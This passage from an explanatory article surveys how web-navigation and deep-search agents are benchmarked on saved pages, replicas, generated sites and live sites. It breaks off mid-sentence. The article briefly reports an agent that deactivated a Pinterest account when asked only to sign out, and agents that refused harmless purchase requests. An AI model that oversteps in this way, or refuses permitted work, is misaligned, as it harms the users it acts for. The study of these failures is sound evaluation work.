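# Web Navigation and Deep-Search Questions as Tests of Language-Model Agents

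## What a web agent does and why it is tested on websites

A web agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that repeatedly reads web pages and chooses the next action until it ends the task. Researchers test these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. There are two kinds of web benchmark, navigation and deep search. In a navigation task, the agent operates a website, for example by filtering a list of flats or submitting a form. A deep-search question has a short, checkable answer that the agent can find only by combining evidence from many pages.

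### One task, step by step

Suppose a library user asks an agent to reserve the large-print edition of *Middlemarch* for pick-up at the Northgate branch. The agent starts on the library's home page, with the user already logged in.

The model cannot open a page or press a button by itself, so the software around it, called the harness, does this. The harness loads the page in a browser, turns it into something the model can read, sends it to the model along with the goal, and carries out the action the model returns. The harness also includes the model's tools and prompts, handles its memory, and limits how long an attempt may run.

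There are three common ways to present a page to an agent, and *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of self-hosted working websites, provides all of them. The agent may get the page's HTML source code as a tree of nested elements (the Document Object Model, or DOM), a screenshot, or the accessibility tree. The accessibility tree, which screen readers for blind users also rely on, is a reduced version of the DOM that keeps only the elements useful for displaying the page's content and lists each with its role, text and properties. On the library's home page, one line of it might be `[41] searchbox "Search the catalogue"`, where 41 is an identifier that the harness added.

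Page length is a major factor in choosing how to present a page to an agent. A single page can easily exceed 64,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads) and sometimes a million, according to *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), while typical models can hold 128,000 or 256,000 at once. An accessibility tree takes less space but omits visual details, such as which of two unlabelled pictures shows the blue jacket. A screenshot keeps those details, but the agent then has to work out where on the image to click.

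In the library example, the agent's action after the first observation is to type "Middlemarch" into element 41 and press Enter. The site returns a page with fourteen records. The agent clicks the filter for large print, and one record remains. It opens the record, finds a pick-up menu preset to the central library, changes the menu to Northgate and clicks "Place hold". A new page shows that the user is third in the queue.

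The agent now has to decide to stop, which is itself an action. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, lists it as "terminate", which ends the attempt with a final answer and a status of success or failure. If the agent terminates one click early, with the right book and branch on screen, the hold isn't placed, and if it fails to recognise the confirmation page, it may place a second hold.

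Most web agents have similar lists of actions. Zhou and colleagues sort theirs into operations on the page (click, hover, type, scroll), operations on tabs, and moves between addresses, such as opening a URL or going back. The agent can point to an element by its identifier or by its screen coordinates. Identifiers let it pick from a numbered list, while coordinates require it to find the element in an image, which it can fail to do even when it has chosen the right one. The MAI-UI Team's agent can also run commands on a computer, call outside services such as a search engine, and ask the user a question before a payment or another step with consequences.

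### The loop as a formal problem

Researchers usually write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of sequential choice under incomplete information. The version that Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, use has these parts, with the goal written out separately:

- a goal *g*, the instruction in plain language;
- a set of states *S*, where a state is the full condition of the website and the browser, including databases that the agent never sees;
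- a set of observations *O*, and a function that turns the current state sₜ into what the agent receives, oₜ;
- a set of actions *A*;
- a transition function *T*, which gives the next state: sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ);
- an outcome *R*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure and arrives only at the end.

At each step, the agent chooses aₜ based on the goal and the history so far, (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). The trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw, did and answered in one attempt. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) implements this scheme as a programming interface, in which a browser and a chat window supply the observation and the reward, and the agent supplies the next action.

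The agent observes only part of the state. If another reader joined the queue for *Middlemarch* a second ago, the state has changed, but the agent will not learn of it until some page shows it. In *MMInA* (2024), a benchmark of tasks that run across several websites, the state space is the content of the whole internet plus the condition of the browser and the agent, so the agent can see only a small part of it.

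The notation simplifies what happens when an agent browses. Both Zhou and colleagues and Ishmam and Marino treat *T* as deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same page. That is reasonable for a site that researchers host and reset. On a public site, other people and the site's own software can change the state between clicks, so the same click on the same visible page can lead somewhere else. The history is also rarely complete. Ishmam and Marino give the model only the latest observation and its own earlier responses, because a stack of full pages can overflow the model's memory or confuse it. If such an agent reads a price on its second page and needs it on its ninth, it must have included the price in an earlier response.

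Even a score of 0 or 1 needs some interpretation. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) score a task 1 when a reasonable user would consider it done. An agent can therefore do everything right and still get a 0 because the item was sold out or the site required a login.

### What "unstructured" and "dynamic" mean

Web pages are *unstructured* in the sense that people build them for other people, in no common format. One museum lists its opening hours in a table, another writes "closed Mondays except in August" halfway down a paragraph, and a third posts a photograph of the sign on its door. Software avoids this variation when it gets its data through an API, an interface with a fixed format made for programs. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) contrasts such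 APIs with the much larger set of human-readable pages. It also gives a reason to take "unstructured" loosely, since a page's HTML is a strict tree and only the sentences and pictures in it follow no scheme.

*Dynamic* means that content and layout change with time, place, user and the agent's own actions. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, audited WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 public websites, and found several examples of such changes. In one task the agent must find locksmiths in Texas City that are open now, so the answer depends on the time. The sports site ESPN shows or hides ice hockey on its home page according to the visitor's location, and a visitor from the European Union may have to deal with a cookie banner first. In a task from another benchmark, WebArena, the agent must find the date on which "I" last bought shampoo, which depends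 on the user's account.

The agent's own clicks can also change what a page shows. Choosing Northgate in the library's menu might change the waiting time shown from two days to three weeks. Li and colleagues build their tools around the distinction between static information, which arrives with a single page load, and dynamic information, which appears only after some interaction, such as filling in a form or loading more results.

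Layouts also change over the years, and Ishmam and Marino tested how this affects agents. They rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs each, most of them modelled on different eras of the web. They kept the tasks and data fixed, so only the design could explain a difference in scores. Some of the oldest pages put the search box at the bottom, while modern ones may hide it behind an icon or cover the page with a pop-up. Agents that worked from screenshots were more vulnerable to these changes than agents that read text, but the text agents also became sensitive to design changes when the researchers trained them on a single design.

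### Operating a site and searching for an answer

The two kinds of test draw on different skills. To operate a site, an agent has to find the right control, use it correctly and notice what changed. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) divided this work into seven families containing 37 small interactions, such as filtering items with a slider or editing a spreadsheet cell. They also used a language model to label what 15,700 tasks from four earlier benchmarks require. Searching, filtering and extracting information dominated, while dragging made up 0.3% of some 52,000 labels and uploading a file did not occur. This sparse coverage hides agents' weakness at dragging. On the researchers' own test sites, ten small agents with downloadable weights passed 12% of the dragging steps on average, against 38% for the next-weakest family of interactions.

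Answering a deep-search question takes little clicking or form-filling. An invented example is "Which engineer designed both a footbridge that closed within a week of opening and a ferry terminal on an island with fewer than 500 residents?" No search engine will match that question to a page, so the agent has to guess at candidates, look for evidence and drop the engineers who fit only half of the description. *FALCA* (2026) describes similar work for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 such questions, where agents must reword queries repeatedly, find evidence scattered over many pages, and deal with plausible candidates that satisfy only some of the constraints.

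A navigation agent usually gets a browser, while a deep-search agent often gets only two functions. One sends a query and returns a ranked list of results, and the other fetches a page as plain text. In the MAI-UI Team's deep-search environment, the agent has these two functions and never sees a rendered page. Li and colleagues consider the two functions incomplete because some facts appear only after filling in a form or clicking a button, so they add a click function and a fill function.

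The distinction shows up in the MAI-UI Team's own results. Their agent completed 73.6% of WebArena's tasks, compared with the 69.5% they measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On BrowseComp, it answered 64.1% of the questions, compared with the 90.1% they list for GPT-5.5. The set-ups were not identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

However, a benchmark may not measure the skill its label suggests. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately naive agent that sends one query to Google, opens a returned link and looks for the answer there without operating the site. It solved 51% of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager, which is supposed to test navigation. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark they built in response, it solved 22% overall and about 3% of the hardest ones.

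### Why researchers chose the web

One reason to develop agents for the web is that a browser gives them access to shopping, banking, public services, encyclopedias and office software through a single interface. An agent that can use pages made for people does not need every company to build an API. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the web among the main testbeds for agents that use graphical interfaces, because it combines text, visual layout, structured elements and interaction. Games and simulated rooms, which were used earlier to train agents, offer much less language.

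The tasks are also ones that people need to do. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) suggested that agents could spare people tedious jobs such as buying products and booking appointments. Xue and colleagues want this ability measured accurately because it could also displace workers. An error on a real site can cost money, unlike an error in a video game, where the player can try again.

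Web tasks can also be long. Rosset and colleagues put the number of steps anywhere from a handful, for filling in a form, to hundreds, and Liu and colleagues stress that one mistake can ruin the whole sequence. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from an error finishes a 20-step task about 67% of the time, and a 100-step task about 13% of the time. Long tasks therefore reveal differences between agents that look equally good on single steps, and agents that notice and correct their mistakes do better on them.

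Finally, people can often easily check the result, for example by looking for the order in the shop's database. For deep search, *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) notes that finding the evidence for a BrowseComp question can take substantial exploration, but verifying an answer is easy once it is found.

These advantages conflict. A shop with real customers cannot be reset between attempts, so a test that needs resets has to use a practice shop without them. Answers that never change are the easiest to check, but they are also the easiest for a model to have memorised.

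A broader worry is that skill on the web may not indicate general ability. The MAI-UI Team found that GUI-Owl-1.5, a model specialised for graphical interfaces, completed none of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The general-purpose Qwen3.5-27B completed 41% of them.

### From toy pages to the open web

Web agents are older than the language models that now drive them. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) wanted something more realistic than the video games on which reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) had advanced. Crowdworkers wrote tasks as questions and demonstrated the answers on real websites with mouse and keyboard. Reproducibility was already one of the main challenges because of drift, the change in a site's content, layout or functions that alters or breaks a task after someone has written it. The researchers therefore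 stored the web traffic so that agents could practise on an offline approximation of each site. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the computer-use part of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had the codename "World of Bits 2".

The part of World of Bits that other researchers used most was MiniWoB, a collection of synthetic web pages, 160 by 210 pixels, each with one small task such as ticking the right checkboxes or forwarding an email. Its public version had 80 tasks. In 2018, Liu and colleagues extended it as MiniWoB++, adding longer tasks, freer wording and layouts that varied between attempts. On a task that required ticking up to twelve boxes, an agent trained to imitate demonstrations and then by trial and error scored 0%. Liu and colleagues' method, which used the demonstrations to limit which actions the agent tried, scored 84%. The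 weaker agent repeatedly pressed "Submit" before ticking every box, or ticked and unticked the same box in a loop.

MiniWoB had little to offer on decisions that stretch over many pages. WebGPT (2021), which *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023) counts among the early uses of large language models on the web, searched and read through a text-only browser to answer questions, but its training depended on human feedback. WebShop, in 2022, replaced the human with a formula. Yao and colleagues filled a simulated shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon and collected 12,087 written shopping requests. The agent could search or click a text button, and the attempt ended when it bought something. The reward was

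type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1).

One request was for black-and-blue sneakers under $90, good in the rain, with soft soles. It has two attributes (waterproof and soft-soled), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. A waterproof pair in the right colour at $80 but with hard soles earns 3/4. The type match lowers the reward for a product that has the right features but is the wrong kind, such as plant-based meat instead of butter.

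Only a reward of 1 counted as success, so success rates were much lower than average scores. A crude rule that searched for the exact words of the request and bought the first result averaged 45.6 points out of 100 but succeeded in only 9.6% of attempts. The best trained agent of the time averaged 62.4 points and succeeded in 28.7%, while human experts averaged 82.1 points and succeeded in 59.6%. Partial credit gave the crude rule nearly half the available points even though it rarely bought the right product. These figures are now out of date, but the same effect applies to any benchmark that averages partial scores.

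From 2023 on, the field moved towards real websites. Mind2Web (2023) recorded people's demonstrations on sites such as Airbnb and Twitter, according to *LifeMem* (2026). WebArena (2023) let agents act freely on replica sites, which are working imitations that researchers host themselves and can reset to a fixed state. WebVoyager (2024) and Online-Mind2Web (2025) are live-web benchmarks, which run on public websites as they are on the day of the test. BrowseComp (2025) let the agent go anywhere on the web and required only that it return the answer.

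## Choosing the test environment: live sites, saved pages, replicas and generated sites

Testers can use recorded pages, as in Mind2Web, replicas of sites, as in WebArena, or live sites, as in WebVoyager, and they can now also use sites built by language models. The choice affects what an agent can try during a test, whether repeated runs start from the same state, and how much work it takes to keep the test usable.

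### Saved pages

The original Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. For each recorded demonstration, it stores the pages the person saw and what they clicked and typed. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting test as step-wise action prediction on cached snapshots. The model receives the goal, the actions so far and one saved page, and has to name the next action, such as "click this button" or "type this word in that box". The action counts as correct if it matches what the person did. The harness then loads the next page in the recording, regardless of the model's answer.

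Saved pages don't need resetting, because the model's actions don't change them. They also need almost no upkeep, since a page saved in 2023 cannot go offline or change its layout. This makes them an easy way to test whether a model can pick the right control on an unfamiliar page, and a good source of worked examples for training.

But the agent cannot leave the recorded path. Suppose the person in the library example searched for *Middlemarch* and then filtered the results by large print. A model could also do well to open the advanced search form and set both conditions at once, but the recording has no page for that form, so the step counts as wrong. Zhou and colleagues gave this limitation as one reason for building WebArena. They also objected that comparing an agent's actions with a reference sequence ignores whether the agent completed the task.

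Accuracy per step can understate a model's judgement, but it can also overstate how many tasks the model would finish. The harness puts the model back on the person's path after every mistake, so the test doesn't measure whether the model would have noticed the mistake and recovered. According to Yuan and colleagues, Mind2Web's annotation protocol also left out pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to screen out bots, so the recordings are simpler than the live web.

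In deep-search tests, the equivalent of saved pages is a fixed collection of documents, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus. The agent can still choose its own queries.

### Replicas

Zhou and colleagues chose which sites to build for WebArena by going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They identified four main categories and built one site for each: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system for running an online store. They added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, user manuals and a copy of the English Wikipedia. Where they could, they used the open-source software behind real sites, such as GitLab for code hosting, and filled it with data sampled from the originals. The sites come in Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and a script resets them.

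An agent in a replica can click on anything, so the tester has to check the outcome rather than the route. This is possible because the tester owns the database. If the task was to delete one user's reviews, a program can check the shop's records to see whether they are gone. Researchers later found faults in some of WebArena's checks, however. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates with blanks to fill in, such as "create a {site1} account identical to my {site2} one". An agent that can do one version of a task can often do the others, so the set probably provides less information than 812 unrelated tasks would.

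When WebArena was launched in 2023, the best agent based on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of its tasks and people completed 78.24%. By October 2025, *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) had reached 69.6%. Researchers still use WebArena when they need many runs under equal conditions. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) used 400 of its tasks to test whether a defence against malicious text on web pages makes an agent less useful. Across three recent models and five runs of every task, the agent averaged 55.12% without the defence and 53.55% with it. On public sites, a few redesigned menus could have caused a difference of about 1.6 points, so the comparison is only meaningful if the pages stayed the same throughout.

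Garg, Caples and colleagues, in *REAL*, list the overhead of running servers among WebArena's drawbacks. Their replicas imitate 11 well-known sites under names such as Omnizon (Amazon), Staynb (Airbnb) and UDriver (Uber). They wrote the sites from scratch and host them publicly, so a tester needs only the address. Prices, availability, messages and the date never change. Each site saves everything the agent does in the browser's local storage, which gives each tester a private copy of the site. Visiting a special address clears that storage. Another address lists every difference between the starting state and the current one. A scoring program compares those differences with the expected values, and a booking passes only if all of them match.

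This control also lets a tester cause problems that they would have to wait for on a public site. One setting makes UDriver fail to find a driver, and another slows the network. Some of the 112 tasks are deliberately impossible, such as booking a flight that does not exist, to test whether the agent reports that it failed.

The best model in Garg and colleagues' main comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.07% of the tasks. People who had never seen the sites completed 96.42%, with a three-minute limit per task. The agents often failed to check their work. One tried to add two items to the Omnizon basket, missed the button for the second, and checked out with only one.

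Replicas are convenient partly because they leave things out. The agent starts out logged in on REAL's sites and meets no CAPTCHAs. Nobody else is using the site, so a room can't sell out between two clicks. A replica also doesn't change when the original is redesigned. Keeping up means rebuilding it, as Ishmam and Marino did deliberately to produce six designs per site. Building replicas takes a lot of labour. Yuan and colleagues estimate that TheAgentCompany, a self-hosted imitation of a software firm with 175 tasks, took about 3,000 person-hours, or roughly 17 hours per task.

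### Generated sites

Costs like these are part of what Yuan and colleagues call the benchmark trilemma, the difficulty of making a benchmark realistic, reproducible and large at once. Public sites are realistic but change over time, while replicas stay the same but lack the pop-ups, cookie dialogs and delays of the real web. Both need people to write and check each task, which limits the number of tasks. With WebForge, Yuan and colleagues try to achieve all three goals by having language models do the whole job in four stages.

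One example is a task about booking a wedding venue. In the planning stage, a model drafts the task at a high "temperature", which makes its output more varied. The task is to find a day in May 2026 when a colour-coded calendar shows an affordable price and a separate chart shows the white roses in full bloom. A second model then revises the draft at a lower temperature, adding a preference for Saturdays, some distracting flowers, and a 10% service fee listed on the venue's overview page. Only Saturday 16 May now fits. The correct total for 80 guests is $11,440, made up of $3,200 for the venue, $7,200 for catering and the $1,040 fee. An agent that forgets the fee reports $10,400.

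In the second stage, an agent builds the site as a set of static files, using photographs and product data collected from real websites. There is no server to record a booking, so the site computes a code from the visitor's actions, and the test compares the code the agent reports with the correct one. Encryption and decoy codes make it harder to extract the answer from the page source. In the third stage, another agent looks for faults and adds advertisements, consent prompts and artificial delays. In the last stage, an agent follows the written solution in a real browser, and the pipeline repairs or discards any task the agent cannot finish that way within 50 actions.

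Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 (74%) passed. On a smaller sample, the pass rate fell to 59.5% without the plan revision, and to 51.4% when the third stage was also removed. Deploying a generated site only requires opening a file, and a fresh browser profile resets it.

In the last stage, the checking agent reads the solution before it starts, so it can show that a route to the answer exists. But a test-taker has only the instructions, which could still be unclear or allow a second answer. All 14 model configurations tested failed on the same 107 tasks, including 15 at the easiest of three levels. Some of those 15 may be faulty rather than hard.

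The tests may also favour the models that helped write them. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the wedding task and a Claude model revised it. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the benchmark, with 75.9%, and another Claude model came second, with 69.9%. Yuan and colleagues point out that an independent set of 100 hard browsing tasks ranks the leading models in the same order, which is reassuring, but the comparison covers only three positions.

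WebForge eases the trilemma but does not remove it. A generated shop stocks tens or hundreds of products, while a real one may have millions. The sites also cannot reproduce flight availability that changes by the second, two people editing one document, or data that persists on a server. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they have not formally studied whether scores on generated sites predict scores on real ones. WebForge does provide a cheap supply of new tasks with more clutter than WebArena offers.

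### Live sites

Only public sites have real consent banners, login pages that redirect through Google or Microsoft, and frames that embed one company's page inside another's. Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, in *WebSP-Eval*, found that even a few clicks on such pages are hard to record and play back. Chrome's recording tool failed on sites such as Grammarly, where the page keeps rebuilding itself and its elements change identity, and it sometimes missed elements inside embedded frames. The researchers wrote their own tool, which looks for each button by its identifier, then by its label and nearby text, and finally by its position among the clickable elements on the page.

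If the agent only has to look something up, a live test is easy to reset, because a new browser profile is enough. Hosting costs nothing. The main work is checking that the tasks still make sense as the sites change. Because of this drift, Andreux and colleagues used a curated set of 590 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks.

Accounts make resetting much harder, because the site saves the changes made by the last agent. WebSP-Eval tests agents on security and privacy tasks, such as refusing cookies, hiding parts of a profile or ending old sessions, with 200 combinations of task and starting state on 28 live sites. If one agent switches off email notifications, the next agent finds them already off, and the correct response is to leave them alone. Opening a new account for every run would solve this, but Ramesh and colleagues judged that it would not scale. Instead, they made one recording of the clicks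 that lead to each setting. A script replays those clicks before every run, checks the setting and changes it only if necessary.

Most on-off settings appear in the test twice, once starting from "on" and once from "off". This showed that the agents tended to click even when the setting was already right, which a single starting state would have hidden. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, still succeeded in 82.5% of cases without directions to the right settings page. Another agent was asked to sign out of Pinterest and deactivated the account instead. A replayed script may not undo such a mistake, because it restores only the settings that its makers thought of.

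Ramesh and colleagues had to leave out banking sites and sites that require two-factor or biometric authentication. On the remaining sites, they used automatic CAPTCHA solvers and a browser driver designed to avoid bot detection. Even a live test therefore covers only the sites that testers can access.

*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) also offers both kinds of environment. It has 870 data-analysis tasks on 29 sites, most of them sources of public data such as government portals. A typical task is to collect figures from several pages, compute a trend and write it up. One track uses the live sites, whose layouts and datasets change. The other uses containers that hold frozen copies of some of the sites, so researchers can compare a new agent with one tested years earlier. Two of the sites, a forum and a shop, would let an agent post or buy things. Both come from WebArena, which keeps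 those actions away from real users and sellers.

The main results are for the live track. The best agent succeeded in 22.2% of tasks, while people with data-science experience succeeded in about 90%, with up to 30 minutes per task. Running one agent on the same tasks in both tracks would show how much difficulty the live conditions add, which neither score shows alone.

### Actions with consequences

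Purchases, bookings and job applications are among the tasks people would most like to delegate, but they are the hardest to test on real sites. An agent can place any number of orders on a replica without buying anything, whereas a successful test order on a public site is a real purchase. Live benchmarks such as WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web have mostly kept to tasks that involve looking things up.

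*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs such tasks on live sites without the real-world consequences. Its 153 tasks cover 144 platforms and include ordering a meal, applying for a flat and getting car insurance quotes. For each task, a person first went through the whole process in a recording browser and identified the one network request that would make it take effect, such as the message that places the order. During a test, software monitors the agent's outgoing traffic. If a request matches the identified one, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site. It lets all other requests through.

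The agent acts for an invented person with an address, a résumé, a working email account and a fake credit card. Each run starts in a clean browser and can last up to 30 minutes. A language model acting as judge then compares the record of the agent's attempt with the human's and decides whether the agent passed.

The blocked request is useful evidence, but it isn't enough to decide whether a run passed. In one order for skincare products, the shop's checkout software sent a matching request while the agent was still typing the street address, so a check on the request alone could have passed an order that the agent never placed. The published success rates of the eight models work out to 215 passes in 1,224 runs, but the block was triggered in only 111 runs, so in at least 104 passes the judge had no intercepted final request to look at. The rules allow some of these passes, for example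 when an agent did everything correctly up to a phone-verification step.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate, 33.3%. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% of the tasks, GLM-5 completed 24.2%, and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. Of the 153 tasks, 68 were not solved by any model. Zhang and colleagues contrast these scores with much higher ones on older benchmarks and conclude that strong results on those benchmarks do not carry over to everyday tasks on live sites.

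Their analysis of the failures complicates that conclusion, because the scores depend on access to the websites and willingness to act as well as skill at using them. They examined 26 of Sonnet's failed runs, some of which failed for more than one reason. A bot defence stopped the agent in eight, and in seven it did nearly everything but never made the final submission. It got stuck at a login or sign-up page in five and chose the wrong version of a product in four. GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs by itself and used the browser's tools only four times in its median run. Some agents also refused harmless requests because the action had consequences.

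All of these failures count for someone who wants to know whether an agent will get the shopping done. But the test may overstate how often sites would block a customer's agent. The test browser starts with no history or cookies, and the agent types a character every 3 to 16 milliseconds, whereas people took around 200 milliseconds. An agent working in its owner's everyday browser might look less suspicious, although nobody has measured this on ClawBench.

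The block worked in all 153 human runs. The researchers also checked about 178,000 other requests that could have changed something on a server and found none that committed the user to anything irreversible. But the block covers only the request recorded for each task. One agent, told to apply for a flat on Zillow, ended up with a contact message on a different rental site, where the block had nothing to match. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their system makes arbitrary browsing safe. They left out tasks with paid subscriptions, mandatory phone codes, identity documents or several irreversible steps in a row, so some of the most consequential transactions remain untested.

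Live runs are also expensive. A single pass through ClawBench with Sonnet costs about $1,150 in model fees alone, an average of $7.51 per task, compared with about $98 for a pass with GLM-5. Zhang and colleagues say cost limited how many repeated trials they could report.

### Realism against repeatability

The steep drops in score between older and newer benchmarks are weaker evidence for live testing than they look, because other differences between the benchmarks could explain them. Hsu and colleagues report that the agent Browser Use, running on GPT-4o, completes about 80% of WebVoyager's tasks but 12.9% of theirs. Both tests use live sites, so something else must cause the difference, most likely the tasks. The gap between WebArena and ClawBench can't be attributed to live sites alone either, since the two differ in their tasks and harnesses as well as in their sites. Measuring how live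 conditions affect a score would require running the same agent on the same tasks on live and non-live sites.

A replica may also be more realistic than a live site for testing how an agent behaves when something rare goes wrong. ClawBench has real checkouts but cannot produce a payment failure on demand, while REAL can simulate such faults on its replica sites.

The case for controlled testing is stronger, because a tester can restore a replica exactly but cannot restore Amazon. Scores still vary on a fixed site because models vary from one attempt to the next, which is why Choudhary and colleagues repeated every task five times even on WebArena. Live tests can also partly make up for their lack of control. WebSP-Eval restores the account settings, and ClawBench keeps video, screenshots and network traffic so that other people can check a verdict even if they can no longer rerun the task.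 Testing all the competing agents within the same few days would also help, because they would face much the same sites.

Controlled tests may put models in the wrong order, as well as getting the percentages wrong. On WebForge's generated sites, Gemini 3 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 3 Flash by 75.9% to 67.1%. On ClawBench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 19.0% and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 9.8%, partly because the Pro model ran out of time in more than a third of its runs. The comparison is imperfect because the two Pro models are different versions. Still, someone who chose the larger model for online errands because of its WebForge score could well have chosen wrongly.

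It seems best to choose the environment to suit the test's purpose. A controlled environment can support a claim that one agent is better than another under stated conditions, but a claim about what users will experience must be based on tests on live sites and state when the tests were run.

| Purpose | Environment | Why it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from demonstrations | Saved pages, such as Mind2Web | Every step comes with a person's answer | The agent never practises recovering from its own mistakes |
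| Training by trial and error | Replicas such as REAL, or generated sites | Resets are quick, mistakes are harmless and a program can score each attempt | The agent may learn the quirks of those sites, so the final test should use others |
| Comparing models or harnesses | Replicas such as WebArena; generated sites where many new tasks are needed | Every agent starts from the same state, and repeated runs are affordable | The order may differ on live sites |
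| Forecasting real use: finding information, changing settings | Live sites, with account states restored as in WebSP-Eval | The agent meets real banners, frames and logins | The result holds for the sites and dates tested |
| Forecasting real use: purchases, bookings, applications | Live sites with the final request blocked, as in ClawBench | The agent reaches the real last step without placing an order | Bot defences affect the score, repeats are expensive, and the riskiest transactions are missing |

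## Writing navigation tasks for sites that change

Tasks on a live site depend on pages the tester doesn't control. A shop can drop a product, move a filter or redesign its checkout at any time without warning testers. Careful wording can limit how many tasks each change breaks. It also helps on sites that never change, because agents and the people who grade them can read a vague task differently.

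### How quickly tasks expire

The best evidence on task expiry comes from Mind2Web, whose tasks date from 2023. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96 of 780 Mind2Web tasks (12%) no longer worked on the live sites about a year after their release. The 780 excluded tasks that mentioned specific dates or times, so the rate for an ordinary mixture of tasks was probably higher. Xue and colleagues later checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or outdated.

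The extra time between the two checks can't explain the whole gap, since a loss of 12% a year adds up to only 23% over two years. Xue and colleagues also used a broader definition, which covered both tasks that had become impossible and tasks whose recorded route to the result was out of date, even if an agent could still reach the result another way.

Pan and colleagues turned 542 of their tasks into a live benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, and monitored it for three months. In that time, 7 tasks expired and the recorded route changed for another 11. At that rate, about 5% of the tasks would expire in a year and the routes of another 8% would change, though three months is a short period to extrapolate from.

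Expired tasks lower every agent's score. If 12% of a benchmark's tasks no longer work, an agent that can complete 80% of the working ones scores about 70% overall. A newer agent can therefore look worse than an older one that was tested when all the tasks still worked.

### What was wrong with WebVoyager

Akkil and colleagues had two annotators independently review all 643 WebVoyager tasks, and also compared how earlier studies had run the benchmark. They list 11 shortcomings. Five concern the tasks: they don't require the agent to stay on a particular site, some are ambiguous, some have fixed dates, some depend on the time of day, and some are too easy. The other six concern how people run and report the test: the browser's location, the treatment of CAPTCHAs, the scoring method, differing definitions of success, inconsistent changes to the task list, and reports that give little more than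 a success rate.

More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. About 15% barely need a web agent. One of these was to find the men's 100-metre world record, which a model may remember from training or can find with a single search. Akkil and colleagues replaced it with a question about the earnings-per-share target in a 2023 Adobe press release. This takes more navigation, but the answer is also fixed, so a model trained on the press release could still know it.

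The revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks, with 35 for each of 14 sites and 45 that start from a search engine. OpenAI's Operator agent completed 68.6% of them, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager.

### Rewriting a task

In one task that was rewritten because its dates had expired, the agent originally had to search for a hotel in Bali with free Wi-Fi and air conditioning for a stay from 1 to 4 January 2024.

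The task starts on Booking.com, but the instruction doesn't name the site. An agent that has trouble with the site can switch to another travel site or a search engine, so two agents may end up doing tasks of different difficulty. Akkil and colleagues name the site in the instruction and fail any agent that finishes the task elsewhere. They argue that this restriction is also more realistic for companies, which often allow only approved sites.

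A task that names a site depends on that site. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of broad information-seeking tasks, lets agents choose their own sources and checks only the information they return, so a change to one site does less harm. This approach suits a test of searching, but a navigation test measures whether the agent can operate a given site, so its instructions have to name the site.

Task writers also need to define what counts as finishing. One annotator might pass an agent that brings up a page of hotels, while another might expect it to choose one. A similar WebVoyager task tells the agent to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, although its author only wanted the agent to find one. An agent that followed the wording would continue to the payment page.

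Akkil and colleagues changed "book" to "find", but their version still contains "highly-rated" and "near". They give annotators written criteria for every task, which helps explain why the annotators agreed in 95.9% of cases. But an agent that sees only the instruction can't know which ratings and distances the annotators will accept. Putting "a guest rating of at least 8, within one kilometre" in the instruction would give the agent and the annotators the same rule.

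Dates need more care. People who reused WebVoyager often moved the old dates into the future by hand, and many didn't explain how. One team added eight months to each date. Moving a date makes the task possible again, but it can change the difficulty, because many date pickers move forward one month per click. An agent may need no clicks to find the right month for a date next week, but seven for a date seven months away.

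Akkil and colleagues replace the dates with a formula, which a script evaluates when the test starts. Check-in is the current date plus 20 days and check-out is the current date plus 24, so a test on 30 April 2025 produces a stay from 20 to 24 May. The check-in date always falls in the current month or the next one, which keeps the number of clicks nearly constant. The formula lengthens the stay from three nights to four, which is harmless here but would matter if the task set a maximum total price.

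A simple date formula can miss the reason a task needs a particular date. The Louvre task is for "the weekend of March 3-5, 2024", but 3 March 2024 was a Sunday. Setting the start date 20 days after the current date would repeat that mistake on most days of the week, so a template for a weekend should start on a Friday.

With these changes, the hotel task could read:

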